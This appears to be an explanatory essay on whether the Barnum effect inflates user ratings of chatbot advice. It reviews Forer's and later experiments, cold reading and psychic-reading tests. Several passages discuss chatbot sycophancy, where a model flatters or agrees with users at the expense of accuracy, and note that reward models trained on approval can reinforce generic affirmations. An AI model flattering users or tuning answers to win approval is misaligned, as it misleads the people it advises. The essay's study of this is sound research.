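# The Barnum effect in user ratings of chatbot advice

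## What the Barnum effect is and how chatbot advice gets rated

The Barnum effect is people's tendency to rate a description that fits almost anyone as an accurate account of themselves. Psychologists also call it the Forer effect, after Bertram Forer, who in 1948 gave every student in a class the same personality sketch, which they rated as highly accurate. Horoscopes and palm readings rely on the effect, and chatbot advice may too. Many people now consult chatbots about work, love and health. The companies that run the chatbots ask users to rate the answers and use the ratings to train and test later models.

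In an invented exchange, a user writes that they feel stuck after six years in the same job and asks whether to leave. The chatbot replies: "It makes sense that you feel torn. Part of you values stability, and part of you is ready for something more. You clearly care about doing work that matters. Before you decide, look at your finances, talk to someone you trust, and picture the life you want a year from now. Whatever you choose, it took courage to ask." The user feels understood and presses the thumbs-up button.

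Nearly everyone who asks that question feels torn. A statement that is true of most people but worded as if it were about the reader is called a Barnum statement. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, repeat an earlier classification of these statements: some are vague, some are double-headed ("generally cheerful and optimistic but get depressed at times"), some describe what is typical of the reader's group, and some are favourable. The chatbot's reply contains all four types. "Work that matters" is vague, the line about stability and something more is double-headed, feeling torn is typical of people who ask about quitting, and the remark about courage is favourable. The remark about courage is also an affirmation, meaning wording that approves of the user's feelings, character or choices.

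The psychologist Paul Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, proposed the name "Barnum effect" and meant it as a reproach to fellow psychologists, whose test reports often fitted the patient "largely or wholly by virtue of their triviality". Write of a psychiatric patient that they have some trouble relating emotionally to others, and you will nearly always be right, with or without a test. Meehl also worried about the company such remarks keep, because safe statements give cover to the riskier guesses placed among them. If the chatbot's reply had ended with "so hand in your notice", the safe sentences before it might have lent that advice some credit it had not earned. (Meehl's essay happens to open with a man unhappy in his job. He is too busy for 14 hours of tests, so the famous counsellor offers to have an assistant take them for him.)

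A user's thumbs-up could reflect felt fit, which is how well a person thinks an answer suits them in particular. It is much weaker evidence of real fit, which is how much better the answer suits this person than it would suit others who asked a similar question. Suppose two people send the message about feeling stuck. One has an offer from another firm that lapses on Friday. The other has no savings and a child whose medical care depends on the employer's insurance. They get the same reply and both think it suits them, so felt fit is high. Real fit is close to zero because the reply doesn't address any of their differences. Real fit can also be high when felt fit is low. "Wait until your bonus arrives in March" may be exactly right for one user and useless to most others, yet still strike that user as curt.

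Personality researchers measure a similar distinction when they study how well one person judges another. They separate normative accuracy, which comes from knowing what people are like on average, from distinctive accuracy, which comes from knowing this person. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains that this is necessary because most people resemble the average, so a judge who knows nothing about a stranger can still score well by describing the average person. *Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of online dating, corrects for this by subtracting the average profile from each individual's profile and working with what is left. Real fit applies the same subtraction to advice. If experts would score the chatbot's reply 7 out of 10 for the user who got it, and 7 on average for everybody else who asked, its real fit is zero, even though it still scores 7 for that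 user.

People can sometimes tell whether feedback that seems accurate is also specific to them. In a 1984 experiment by Harris and Greene, which Dickson and Kelly review, subjects rated accuracy and individuality separately. They rated Barnum feedback as more accurate than feedback from a genuine test, but less individual. In a swap test, people rate their own answer and one written for someone else without knowing which is which, so the test doesn't rely on their insight. Checking what information went into an answer can also help. In October 2024, the software developer Simon Willison tried a prompt that drew on the notes ChatGPT had stored about him, and got back praise that sounded deep. When he read the notes, he saw that the praise meant little more than that he had mentioned some projects.

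The classic Barnum effect concerns descriptions of a person, but chatbot advice also includes recommendations. "Part of you values stability" describes the user, while "look at your finances" tells the user what to do. Evidence on the effect applies directly to the descriptive sentences. It is plausible that these sentences also raise users' ratings of the recommendations that accompany them, but that is an extra assumption.

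### Ratings, and what a reward model does with them

The simplest rating is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Some services show two answers side by side and ask the user to pick one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company looks at both kinds of rating, along with patterns of use, when it tests a new model on a small number of ChatGPT users.

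Surveys can collect more detailed ratings. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants rated a conversation overall on a five-step scale from very poor to excellent, which researchers can treat as numbers. The survey also included the statement "The assistant understood what I was saying", which comes close to asking directly whether participants felt the responses fit them.

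Companies and researchers also infer ratings from users' behaviour. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta improved the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They experimented with signals such as a "love" emoji, or whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. *WildReward* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a second language model classifies the user's next message as positive, neutral or negative feedback on the previous answer. These labels are noisy. For example, users sometimes complain when a model has rightly refused a sensitive request. None of these methods measures whether the answer would have suited someone else just as well, and most record the rating before the user has had time to act on the advice.

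Preference data consists of records of which answers people chose or rated higher. People cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so engineers use the preference data to train a stand-in, called a reward model, until it tends to score the answers people chose above the ones they passed over. Then the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI describes this scoring and adjusting similarly, and adds that it uses many signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users.

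A reward model of this kind scores an answer using only the text of the conversation and the answer, so it has no information about the user's savings or family unless the text includes it. If answers with warm, general sentences reliably get approval, the model will score such answers higher, regardless of how useful the advice was to the users who approved it.

Who does the rating matters a good deal. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators, who in one of two set-ups judged conversations that had already taken place. The Barnum effect can't directly influence those ratings, because the answer doesn't describe the annotator, who can at most guess that the user would feel understood. Meta also asked annotators to flag "templated" responses, which contain patterns or phrases that recur across responses or conversations. Someone who reads hundreds of conversations can notice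 these much more easily than a user who sees only their own. Users' thumbs ratings played a smaller part at Meta, where a model that predicted them helped select answers for later training.

### The three links

For the Barnum effect to distort chatbots by way of their ratings, three things have to be true:

1. General, affirming answers feel personally fitting to the people who get them (the felt-fit link).
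2. Felt fit raises ratings beyond what the advice deserves (the rating link).
3. Those ratings steer how companies train or evaluate their models (the training link).

The worry needs all three, and no known experiment tests them together on chatbot advice. The evidence has to come link by link.

Decades of research on personality sketches support the felt-fit link, but there is much less research on chatbot advice, and some evidence points the other way. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites research in which users of mental health chatbots named generic replies as a principal shortcoming. People also notice real personalisation, in which a model uses information about the individual user to tailor its answers. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants talked with a model over time about relationships. Those who had a personalised model rated it as more personalised than the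 control group rated theirs, by a substantial 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations or so. Neither finding rules out the link, though. Users complain only about the replies they recognise as generic, and an effective Barnum statement doesn't seem generic to them.

Testing whether the Barnum effect inflates ratings requires a measure of the advice's quality that doesn't depend on those ratings. Quality is hard to define here because feeling understood may be part of what the user wanted, and a user who rates advice higher for that reason isn't making a mistake. The rating is inflated if that feeling raises the user's score for something else, such as accuracy or usefulness.

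How user ratings affect a chatbot's training depends largely on whose ratings the company collects and how much weight it gives them against other signals. In 2025, after a GPT-4o update that relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings went wrong, OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". This shows that ratings can change a deployed model, but not that users' feeling that the advice fit them caused this change, since an agreeable answer may be quite specific to the user.

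Psychologists had already noticed a similar problem in their own profession. Dickson and Kelly warned that clients' praise may reward clinicians more for vague, general interpretations than for accurate, specific ones. A clinician can doubt that praise, but training a chatbot on user ratings reinforces whatever users rate highly, unless engineers add some other signal.

### Sycophancy, politeness and placebo effects

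Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It differs from the Barnum effect, which is a tendency of the reader, and either can occur without the other. The two are easy to confuse, and the 2024 thesis *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* stresses their resemblance.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a response sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives some cue, such as a belief or a self-image, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift compromises "epistemic integrity", for example by distorting a fact or leaving a premise unexamined. Politeness and warmth alone do not count. If the user had written "quitting with no savings is the brave thing to do, isn't it?" and the chatbot had agreed, all three conditions would hold. A Barnum statement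 needs no cue, because it requires no knowledge of the user. This suggests testing whether the answer changes when the user's stated view does. Sycophantic agreement would change with the view, while the reply about stability and something more could stay the same for a person itching to resign and a person who dreads it.

The Barnum effect and sycophancy overlap in flattery. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement with the user's position from praise, which is how positively a model judges the position, the contribution or the person. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours. "It took courage to ask" is a Barnum statement and arguably also unearned praise, so a high rating for it would not show whether the Barnum effect or the praise was responsible.

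In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) expect stock flattery such as "That's a great idea" to have limited persuasive force, and flattery with personal details to do more harm. They offer this as a proposition to test. Barnum statements don't fit neatly into either category, because they are stock phrases that pass for personal ones. Conversation can make stock and personal remarks even harder to tell apart. Cold readers know nothing about a stranger at first, but they seem to because they start with general statements and use the stranger's reactions to sharpen their guesses. A chatbot that opens with a safe remark and then builds on the user's reply would do much the same.

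Politeness also inflates ratings when people think an answer was mediocre but mark it kindly anyway. Reeves and Nass (1996) found that people rated a computer higher when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did. This might matter for chatbots that ask users to rate them. However, the finding may be out of date. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the original study and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that people may behave this way only with technology that is still new, so it is unclear whether they do so with chatbots. Researchers can test for politeness by keeping the answer fixed and changing who asks for the rating.

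A placebo effect comes from expectation. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an experiment by Denisova and Cairns in which players who expected a game to have adaptive AI had a better experience, even though nothing in the game adapted. For written advice, the equivalent is the label effect, which is the change in ratings of the same text caused only by what people are told about it. Raised expectations do not always last through use. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants expected to do better with a supposed AI aid, but their ratings after the task showed no difference.

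The Barnum effect and the label effect are hard to separate in practice. Forer's students believed that the sketch described them personally, and that belief acts as a label. A test that isolates the Barnum effect has to give everyone the same label and vary whether they read the answer to their own question or to someone else's.

### When general advice is good advice

Not every high rating for a general answer is a sign of the Barnum effect. Dickson and Kelly point out that people accept many Barnum statements "because they do fit", and the same is true of advice. Most people thinking of leaving a job, for example, should look at their finances first.

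Although Meehl named the effect in scorn, he also gave the best argument for general answers. Suppose a test sign correctly identifies 85 percent of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15 percent of the others, in a clinic where one patient in ten is psychotic. Among 1,000 patients, the test misses 15 of the 100 psychotic patients and flags 135 of the 900 others, for a total of 150 errors. A clinician who ignores the test and judges every patient not psychotic makes 100 errors.

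The same reasoning applies to people who ask a chatbot about quitting their jobs. Suppose one in ten of them should resign at once, and the tone of their messages identifies them about as well as the test sign in Meehl's example identifies patients. A chatbot that tells everyone to line up another job first gives the wrong advice to 100 people in 1,000, while one that tailors its advice to tone gives the wrong advice to 150. The tailored answers are more varied and may well feel more personal, but they are worse overall if both kinds of error matter equally, as Meehl's example assumes. Tailoring works better with a better cue. If a user mentions a signed offer from another firm, telling them to line up another job first is no longer a sensible best guess, because it ignores the decisive fact.

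## Laboratory experiments on general personality descriptions

Most of the evidence for the felt-fit link comes from classrooms, where psychologists gave every student the same personality sketch and asked how well it fitted. Bertram Forer started this line of research because he distrusted the common practice of treating a client's agreement with a reading as proof that the method works, which he called "personal validation" in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949). A night-club graphologist had once offered him this kind of proof that handwriting reveals character, and Forer replied that a psychologist could do as well blindfolded.

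### Forer's class

Thirty-nine students in Forer's introductory course filled in the Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire of his own about such things as hobbies, reading and secret ambitions. A week later each student received a typed sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical. They consisted of 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a news-stand astrology book. "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" was one, and "Security is one of your major goals in life" was another. (A quiz fell on the same day, so Forer could seat the students two places apart without making them suspicious.)

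The students first rated the questionnaire, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), on how well it revealed personality. They then rated the sketch on how well it revealed their own basic characteristics, and marked each statement true, false or uncertain. Forer printed the number of students who gave each rating, and these counts give an average of 4.31 for the questionnaire and 4.26 for the sketch. When he asked who thought the test had done a good job, nearly every hand went up. He then read out the first statement and asked whose sketch had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class started laughing.

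The average student accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. All but one of the 39 students agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 accepted "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic", and 18 accepted a statement about sexual problems. Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but ratings of the questionnaire were not significantly related to the number of statements accepted. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4.

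Forer concluded that people are more likely to make mistakes when they judge a whole personality sketch than when they judge its statements one by one. Users who give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up are also judging it as a whole.

Three weeks later, Forer asked the 32 students who were present to write down their earlier ratings from memory. Eight remembered giving the sketch a lower rating than they had, and nobody remembered giving it a higher one. They knew about the hoax by then, and Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem. Users who rate chatbot advice from memory could shift their ratings in the same way once they know how the advice turned out.

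Meehl introduced the name "Barnum effect" seven years after Forer's paper. He adapted it from his colleague Donald G. Paterson, who used to speak of "personality description after the manner of P. T. Barnum". Paterson used his own sketch in talks to luncheon clubs, and Forer printed it in a footnote. Its claims were riskier than those in Forer's sketch. For instance, it said that readers would never succeed as artists and that they followed sport mostly in the newspaper. Meehl wanted clinical students to be as alert to the Barnum effect as to countertransference, in which a therapist's own feelings about a patient intrude on the treatment.

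Forer had no comparison group. None of his students read the sketch as a description of people in general or received a genuine individual sketch. His average rating of 4.26 therefore reflects several factors, including how true and how pleasant the statements were and how far the students believed he had written the sketch for each of them individually. Later researchers tried to separate these factors by changing one at a time.

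### Telling people that the text is about them

Dickson and Kelly describe a 1972 experiment in which the psychologist C. R. Snyder, working with Larson, gave two groups the same kind of general personality interpretation. Snyder and Larson told one group that the interpretation was specifically for them and the other that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as a more accurate description of themselves. Several later experiments found the same.

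In 1974 Snyder tested whether a stronger claim of this kind has a stronger effect. Startup (1984), in a thesis on astrology, explains the design. Three groups rated the same profile, and all of them believed that it came from astrology. Snyder told one group that it was generally true of people, a second that it came from their year and month of birth, and a third that it came from the year, month and day. The ratings rose from group to group in close to a straight line. SciTechDaily's *The Barnum Effect* (2022) gives the averages as 3.24, 3.76 and 4.38, probably out of 5. (The article describes the groups slightly differently, and has the first group giving the astrologer no birth information at all.)

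Everyone read the same words, so the difference of 1.14 points between the first and last groups is an effect of the label. The effect is large, but the group given the weakest claim still rated the profile 3.24. People seem to find such a text fairly accurate even when they know it is general, and telling them it is personal raises the rating further.

The personal label does not always work. Dickson and Kelly report that Collins, Dmitruk and Ranney found a difference in the expected direction in 1977, but it was not significant. Hinrichsen and Bradley used four tests in 1974 and found no significant difference either. The personal label did slightly better with three of the tests and slightly worse with the fourth, an opinion survey. Dickson and Kelly had doubts about how Hinrichsen and Bradley assigned people to groups.

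In 1973, Merrens and Richards found that people did not think a text fit them better when they had supplied more information. They gave three groups a long, a medium or a short questionnaire, and the group that filled in the short one rated its accuracy and depth highest. An exact date of birth may therefore have worked in Snyder's horoscope study because it singles a person out, not because it adds information. If so, one distinctive detail in a message to a chatbot might make the reply feel more fitting, but length alone would not.

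A chatbot's answer appears under the user's own message and usually addresses them as "you", so users have good reason to think it is for them even without a label saying so. Some services also tell users that an answer draws on earlier conversations. An experiment by Silverman in 1971, which Startup also describes, suggests that such statements could affect choices as well as ratings. Silverman gave students the standard profiles of the 12 signs of the zodiac and asked them to pick the four that described them best. Students tended to pick their own sign's profile when the profiles carried the names of the signs, but picked it no more often than chance when the names were absent.

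### Flattery, authority and the traits of the reader

People usually rate a favourable personality sketch as more accurate than an unfavourable one. The first evidence was indirect. In 1955 Sundberg had judges count the favourable and unfavourable statements in a set of sketches. The sketches people accepted most readily had five times as many favourable statements as unfavourable ones, while the least accepted had twice as many. Later researchers deliberately varied how favourable the sketches were and got the same result. Dickson and Kelly found one exception, a 1973 study by Dmitruk, Collins and Clinger, in which judges scored people's written comments and people did not rate the sketches themselves. Two later experiments that asked for ratings found the usual preference.

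It is less clear that flattery is the cause, because favourable statements may also be true of more people. *Students' Sophistication Level and Confidence in Testing Procedures* (Rutledge, 1995) cites an experiment by Snyder and Shenkel in which favourable and unfavourable profiles no longer differed significantly after the researchers allowed for how often the statements are true of people in general. Rutledge also compared Forer's sketch with a more flattering version and found no significant difference. But this experiment had only 35 students across six conditions, and the ratings were already so high that flattery could raise them only a little.

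A better test would need flattering statements that are true of few people and unflattering ones that are true of many. In *Factors that influence the Barnum Effect*, Farley-Icard tried to collect such statements, called "Rare Virtues" and "Common Faults", and to separate them from Barnum statements, which are both desirable and common. One group of 120 people rated 185 statements either for how true they were of themselves or for how desirable they were, and another group of 70 rated them with other people in mind.

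Users might approve of a chatbot telling them "You clearly care about doing work that matters" because it is pleasant or because nearly everyone agrees with it. A company that trained its model to stop flattering people would address only the first cause. The model could still say "Part of you values stability," which is hardly flattering but which nearly everyone would agree with.

The authority of the source has little effect on how accurate people find a profile. In 1963 Ulrich and colleagues had students test their friends and give them a Barnum profile. The friends knew that the students were inexperienced, but they rated its accuracy at 4.05 on average. The average was 4.38 in an earlier experiment in which a psychologist delivered the profile, and the researchers concluded that people accepted the profiles about equally from either source. Snyder and Larson got the same average, 4.6,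 whether they named a graduate student or a clinical psychologist as the source. Collins and colleagues based one set of profiles on a satirical personality test, and these averaged 3.84, which was not significantly different from the 4.06 for profiles supposedly based on a valid test.

The method that people think produced the text also doesn't make much difference. In *Acceptance of general personality interpretations*, Snyder, Larsen and Bloom (1976) found that people accepted a general interpretation equally whether it supposedly came from psychology, handwriting or astrology. Dickson and Kelly review several experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which descriptions attributed to computers were rated no higher or lower than those attributed to people. In one of them, by Orpen and Jamotte, descriptions attributed to a computer and to a psychologist both averaged 3.48, while those attributed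 to a fellow student averaged 2.37. Dickson and Kelly call this difference non-significant, which would be odd for groups of 29, so the 2.37 may be a misprint.

Acceptance of unfavourable feedback may depend on the status of its source. Rutledge reports that Halperin and colleagues found in 1976 that people accepted both favourable and unfavourable profiles from a high-status source, but accepted the favourable ones more readily when the source had low status. Users who do not regard a chatbot as an authority might therefore penalise it more than a doctor for candour, though participants in these experiments did not rate candid advice.

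People's existing views of testing may matter more than the source an experimenter names. Rutledge's students said they trusted clinical psychologists more than computers (7.2 against 4.9 out of 10), but being assigned one or the other made no detectable difference to their ratings. The half of the students with more confidence in the sources overall rated their profile 86 percent accurate on average, compared with 72 percent for the less confident half. This is a correlation, and it would also appear if some students gave high marks to everything.

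Researchers have also studied which people are most susceptible. Dickson and Kelly found no consistent difference between men and women. People with a strong need for social approval tend to accept favourable profiles and, in an experiment by Mosher, tended to reject unfavourable ones. People who see their lives as controlled by outside forces also tend to be more accepting, although the results vary. Training in psychology seems to help a little. In a 1977 study by Greene, senior psychology students rated Barnum profiles lower than students taking psychology as a minor did. Work experience does not clearly help, since Stagner's personnel managers accepted such profiles as readily as college students did.

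A more recent pair of online experiments, with 965 participants in total, tested whether careful thinking protects people. Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová (2020), in *The Effect of Analytic Cognitive Style on Credulity*, gave everyone the same 12 vague statements. Some participants entered their date of birth and watched a mandala on the screen while the website supposedly calculated their astrological profile. Others believed that the profile came from psychological tests they had just taken. The participants also answered trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. One asked which position a runner holds after overtaking whoever was second. (The answer is second, not first.)

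In the first experiment, which had 473 participants, those who did better on the trick questions were less impressed by the profile. The correlation was −0.25, so performance accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in ratings. Belief in the paranormal was a somewhat stronger predictor, at 0.33. The researchers also told half the participants to think carefully, but this group did not report thinking significantly more carefully than the others. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether making people more reflective would make them harder to impress.

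The average score in this experiment was also much less high for its scale than Forer's, at 4.18 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the later one combined questions about the profile with a question about the method. Still, an adult taking an online survey has less reason to be impressed than a student whose own lecturer has apparently spent a week assessing their personality. Most chatbot users are probably somewhere in between, because they want an answer to their own question.

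### Are the readers simply right?

The psychologist C. Layne objected that accepting these descriptions may not be naive. If a statement is true of nearly everyone, it is very probably true of you, so "accurate" is the correct answer. Layne's experiments around 1980 supported this by showing that people's ratings of a description were related to the traits they actually had (Poškus, 2014, *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*).

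Poškus found the same pattern among Lithuanian students, who completed a 240-item personality questionnaire. One group then received a uniformly positive profile. In this group, students who scored higher on conscientiousness gave higher accuracy ratings to the statement that they were highly conscientious, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation was 0.53 for extraversion, but weak and not significant for openness to experience. These students were comparing the statements with what they knew about themselves.

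But being told that a description is personal also affects how people rate it, so they aren't judging only whether it is true. Snyder's horoscope groups read the same profile, and their average ratings differed by more than a point. In Layne's own results, people also accepted statements more readily as feedback about themselves than as items on a questionnaire.

An experiment by Geoffrey Dean, which Startup describes in detail, is even harder to reconcile with Layne's view. Dean prepared astrological readings that used clear-cut traits instead of vague prose and printed the opposite trait beside each one. Eleven people received readings of their real birth charts. Another 11 received readings of charts that Dean had altered to reverse their meaning as far as possible. He warned everyone about errors of judgement and was openly critical of astrology throughout. The first group accepted 96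 percent of the traits that their charts supposedly showed, and the second accepted 97 percent. Both groups rejected most of the opposites. All the participants were interested in astrology, and the first group had been prepared to pay for a reading, so they may have been unusually willing to agree. Even if some statements are true of everyone, that can't explain why people agreed with these ones, since they accepted or rejected the same trait depending on which side of the page it was on.

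One could reply that the label is itself evidence. If a psychologist says that a test has found you to be insecure, you have some reason to believe it, especially if you aren't sure what counts as insecure. Forer made the related point that most traits are present in everyone to some degree, and that people have no good way to measure how much of a trait they have compared with others. It is reasonable to defer to a test on that question. On this view the students were not gullible, because they drew a sensible conclusion from the false information the experimenters gave them.

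That is a good defence of the students, but it doesn't make their ratings a better measure of the text's quality. If a rating rises by a point while the text stays the same, the extra point reflects something other than quality.

Layne's objection also applies better to the students' ratings of the sketch in Forer's study than to their ratings of the questionnaire. A student who accepted 12 of the 13 statements had good reason to call the sketch accurate, but not to call the questionnaire an excellent test, because anyone could have written those statements without it. Chatbot users can make the same mistake if they rightly agree with "it makes sense that you feel torn" and then conclude that the chatbot has understood their finances.

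Poškus proposes measuring the two parts of acceptance separately. People rate the whole description and then each statement, and the researcher statistically removes from the overall rating whatever the statement ratings can explain. Poškus calls the remainder the Barnum effect. This refinement is useful, but the remainder could also include other influences, such as a good mood or a wish to please the researcher.

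A description can also change how people see themselves. In a 1974 experiment that Dickson and Kelly review, Delaney and a colleague gave people an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and in liking for change. On a personality questionnaire afterwards, the people with the "high" profile rated themselves higher on these traits. Their behaviour may not have changed, but a researcher who checked the profile against their answers would have found that it fitted.

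### Picking out one's own profile

Researchers can also test whether people recognise themselves by giving them a genuine profile and a false one without saying which is which, so that labels can't guide their choice. Startup reviews three such tests of astrology, all published between 1978 and 1981. Participants received a reading of their own birth chart along with readings of other people's charts, and they could not identify their own in any of the tests. In the test by Cummings and colleagues, participants rated most of the readings as moderately or extremely accurate, although only one in three was genuine.

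These results alone don't establish that astrological readings contain no information about the person, though that may well be true. A well-known test that Shawn Carlson published in 1985 shows why. Carlson asked astrologers to match people's birth charts to their results on the California Psychological Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. The astrologers failed, which Carlson took as strong evidence against astrology. But the volunteers who had taken the questionnaire couldn't pick out their own profiles either. They weren't using astrology, so something else made the task hard for them, and it might have made the task hard for the astrologers too.

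Several things could explain why people fail to pick out their own profile in these experiments. They may not know themselves well, or may not know how they compare with others. They may not understand a profile full of technical scales. Most people are also close to average on most traits, so a stranger's genuine profile can fit nearly as well as their own. Some experiments are also too small. Greene, Harris and Macon found in 1979 that senior and graduate students could tell their real profile on the California inventory from an inverted one, while second-year students could not. However, the experiment included only 17 second-year students, too few to detect a small effect. Second-year students did succeed in a second experiment, although according to Dickson and Kelly the proportion who chose correctly was not significantly different from that in the first.

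To rule out most of these explanations, a later experiment gave the same people a task at which they ought to succeed. Participants tried to tell their true astrological summary from a bogus one, and then did the same with personality profiles. They identified their real personality profiles more often than chance would predict, but not their astrological summaries. They therefore knew themselves and understood the task well enough to succeed when the text contained something to recognise. They still rated both kinds of text as highly accurate.

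Studies of chatbots would need the same precaution. If users couldn't tell advice written for them from advice written for someone else, the advice might be generic, or the users might be poor judges of what suits them. Including some advice that independent experts consider highly specific to each user would help distinguish between these explanations.

### From descriptions to advice

Most of the classic experiments asked only how accurate a description seemed. Users can check a description against their own feelings immediately, but they may not find out until later whether a recommendation is useful.

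A few researchers asked about usefulness. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1976 study in which Schroeder and Lesyk had people judge a genuine personality sketch and a Barnum sketch. Clinical psychology students found the genuine one more informative and more useful for clinical work, but first-year students saw no difference. This gives some reason to expect ordinary users to overrate the usefulness of general advice more than trained annotators do. The evidence is weak, though, because first-year students have little idea what a clinician needs, while a user seeking advice about leaving a job knows a good deal about that job.

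Chatbot advice also differs from Forer's personality descriptions because Forer ignored his students' questionnaires, while even a bland answer about quitting a job responds to what the user asked. Users who think that such an answer is for them are partly right, so some of the extra credit they give it is deserved.

Poškus's experiment is a closer parallel, because one of its groups received feedback based on their actual questionnaire results. The 243 students who finished the study received either this accurate profile, an inverted version of their own profile, the uniformly positive one, or a general one that described everybody as average. They rated the profile's accuracy from 1 to 7. The median rating was 5 for the inverted profile and 6 for each of the other three. Students therefore rated the inverted profile only slightly lower, and they rated the accurate profile no higher than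 a description of the average person.

If people rated chatbots in the same way, close attention to the user's circumstances would do little to improve a chatbot's ratings, as long as it avoided obvious mistakes. Such attention might help chatbots more than this, because Poškus's accurate profiles were themselves made of stock sentences, with only three versions for each trait. A chatbot can mention the bonus that a user will receive in March, which is much easier to recognise as one's own than "you are moderately conscientious".

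The way a company collects ratings also affects which of these findings apply. When users rate a single answer, believing that it is meant for them can make them more likely to give it a thumbs-up. When they choose between two answers to the same message, that belief raises their opinion of both about equally, so it shouldn't affect the choice, though the wording still can. Startup reports that in two experiments from the late 1970s, people accepted true descriptions more readily than false ones but rated general, astrological-style descriptions as the most accurate. If users choose between answers on the same basis, they will reject an answer that is plainly wrong about them, but they may still prefer an answer that would suit anybody to one that describes them correctly.

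## Cold reading and blind tests of psychic readings

Forer's students read a fixed text and could not respond to it. Chatbot users hold a conversation, as fortune-tellers' clients do, and conversation makes cold reading possible. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, "cold" probably refers to the customer, who arrives unknown to the fortune-teller.

Ray Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, had read palms for money as a teenager. In 1955 he wrote a mock manual for students, which grew into the best-known account of cold reading. In *Cold Reading*, Hyman (1977) distinguishes the technique from the "stock spiel", a memorised text that suits any client, like Forer's sketch. A cold reader also relies on people being much alike, but then looks for the particular problem that brought this client in, usually one of love, money or health. A chatbot can skip much of this search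 because users tend to name the problem in their first message.

### How a cold reading works

A cold reader first sets the client's expectations. Hyman advises readers to claim little and to warn clients that the words may come out unclear, so clients will have to translate them into terms of their own lives. He considers this the most important rule. Doing so gives the reader an excuse if the reading fails and gets the client to make the statements fit.

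The reader then makes general statements about common kinds of problem and watches the client's eyes, posture and hands. Many of these statements are really questions, a technique Hyman calls "fishing". The reader turns a question into an assertion and builds on it if the client responds, and moves on if the client looks blank. Clients often volunteer details, which the reader later repeats in different words.

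Suppose a man who is thinking of leaving his job visits a palm reader. She sets his expectations by telling him that she only gets impressions, and that he will know better than she does what they mean. She opens with a general statement, "There's a decision you keep putting off." He nods. "Is it about someone close to you?" she asks, which is fishing. He frowns, so she passes over the miss with "No, that comes later," and tries again with "This is more about work." He says yes, his manager has just left and he wonders whether he should go too. "That's the departure I was seeing," she replies, building on the hit with a fact he has just given her. Then she mentions a document, and he supplies the meaning himself by remembering an unopened letter about his pension. She ends with flattery, "You're braver than people realise, and I think you already know what you want." That evening he tells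 a friend that she knew about his manager and his pension, although both details came from him.

Real clients can misremember a reading just as badly. Hyman watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked 75 percent of the time. Afterwards she insisted that she hadn't said a word, and praised the reader for telling her things she had said herself.

Some cold readings contain specific, accurate information. Hyman retells a magician's story about a young widow who visited a character reader in the 1930s. Her jewellery was expensive, her black dress was cheap, and her shoes were a kind advertised for people with foot trouble. The reader guessed that her husband had recently died and left her without money, that she now worked on her feet, and that another man had proposed to her. All of this was right and would have been wrong about most other clients. The reader then told her to marry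 without delay, solely because that was what she had come to hear.

Hyman came to believe in palmistry because his clients were so satisfied. Then a professional mentalist suggested that he tell clients the opposite of what their palms indicated. He did, and the readings were as successful as ever. He had been relying on what Forer called personal validation. A company that judges its chatbot by users' approval could make the same mistake.

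These stories show how a conversation can make a reading seem to fit the client, but nobody compared clients' ratings of readings with and without the chance to react, so we can't tell from them how much the conversation adds.

An experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, which Hyman also describes, comes closer to advice. Garfinkel's subjects believed that a psychiatry department was exploring new ways to advise people about personal problems. Each described a serious problem and then put yes-or-no questions to a "counsellor" in the next room, who answered from a table of random numbers. The typical subject was sure that the counsellor had understood the problem and was giving sound advice. The answers were unrelated to the problems, and the counsellor didn't flatter anyone or make general statements, so the subjects must have supplied the meaning themselves. But Hyman reports no ratings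 and no comparison with a counsellor who actually listened, so subjects might still have valued real advice more.

### Rating readings without knowing whose they are

Mediums claim to pass on messages from the dead to a living client, called the sitter. In 2001 Gary Schwartz and colleagues published an experiment in which two sitters each sat behind a screen and answered the mediums' questions with yes or no. Some months later the sitters scored every statement the mediums had made from −3 to +3. One sitter marked 83 percent of the statements as "definitely correct", and the other marked 77 percent.

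The researchers compared this with guesswork by turning 70 of the statements into questions and asking 68 students to guess the answers. "Your father loved dancing", for example, became "Who loved to dance?" The students were right 36 percent of the time. Wiseman and O'Keeffe (2001) objected in *A Critique of Schwartz et al.'s After-Death Communication Studies* that the students had a much harder task, because a sitter only has to remember some occasion when her father danced, while a student has to name the father. They compared the method to shooting an arrow, drawing a target around it and then asking other archers to hit the bullseye.

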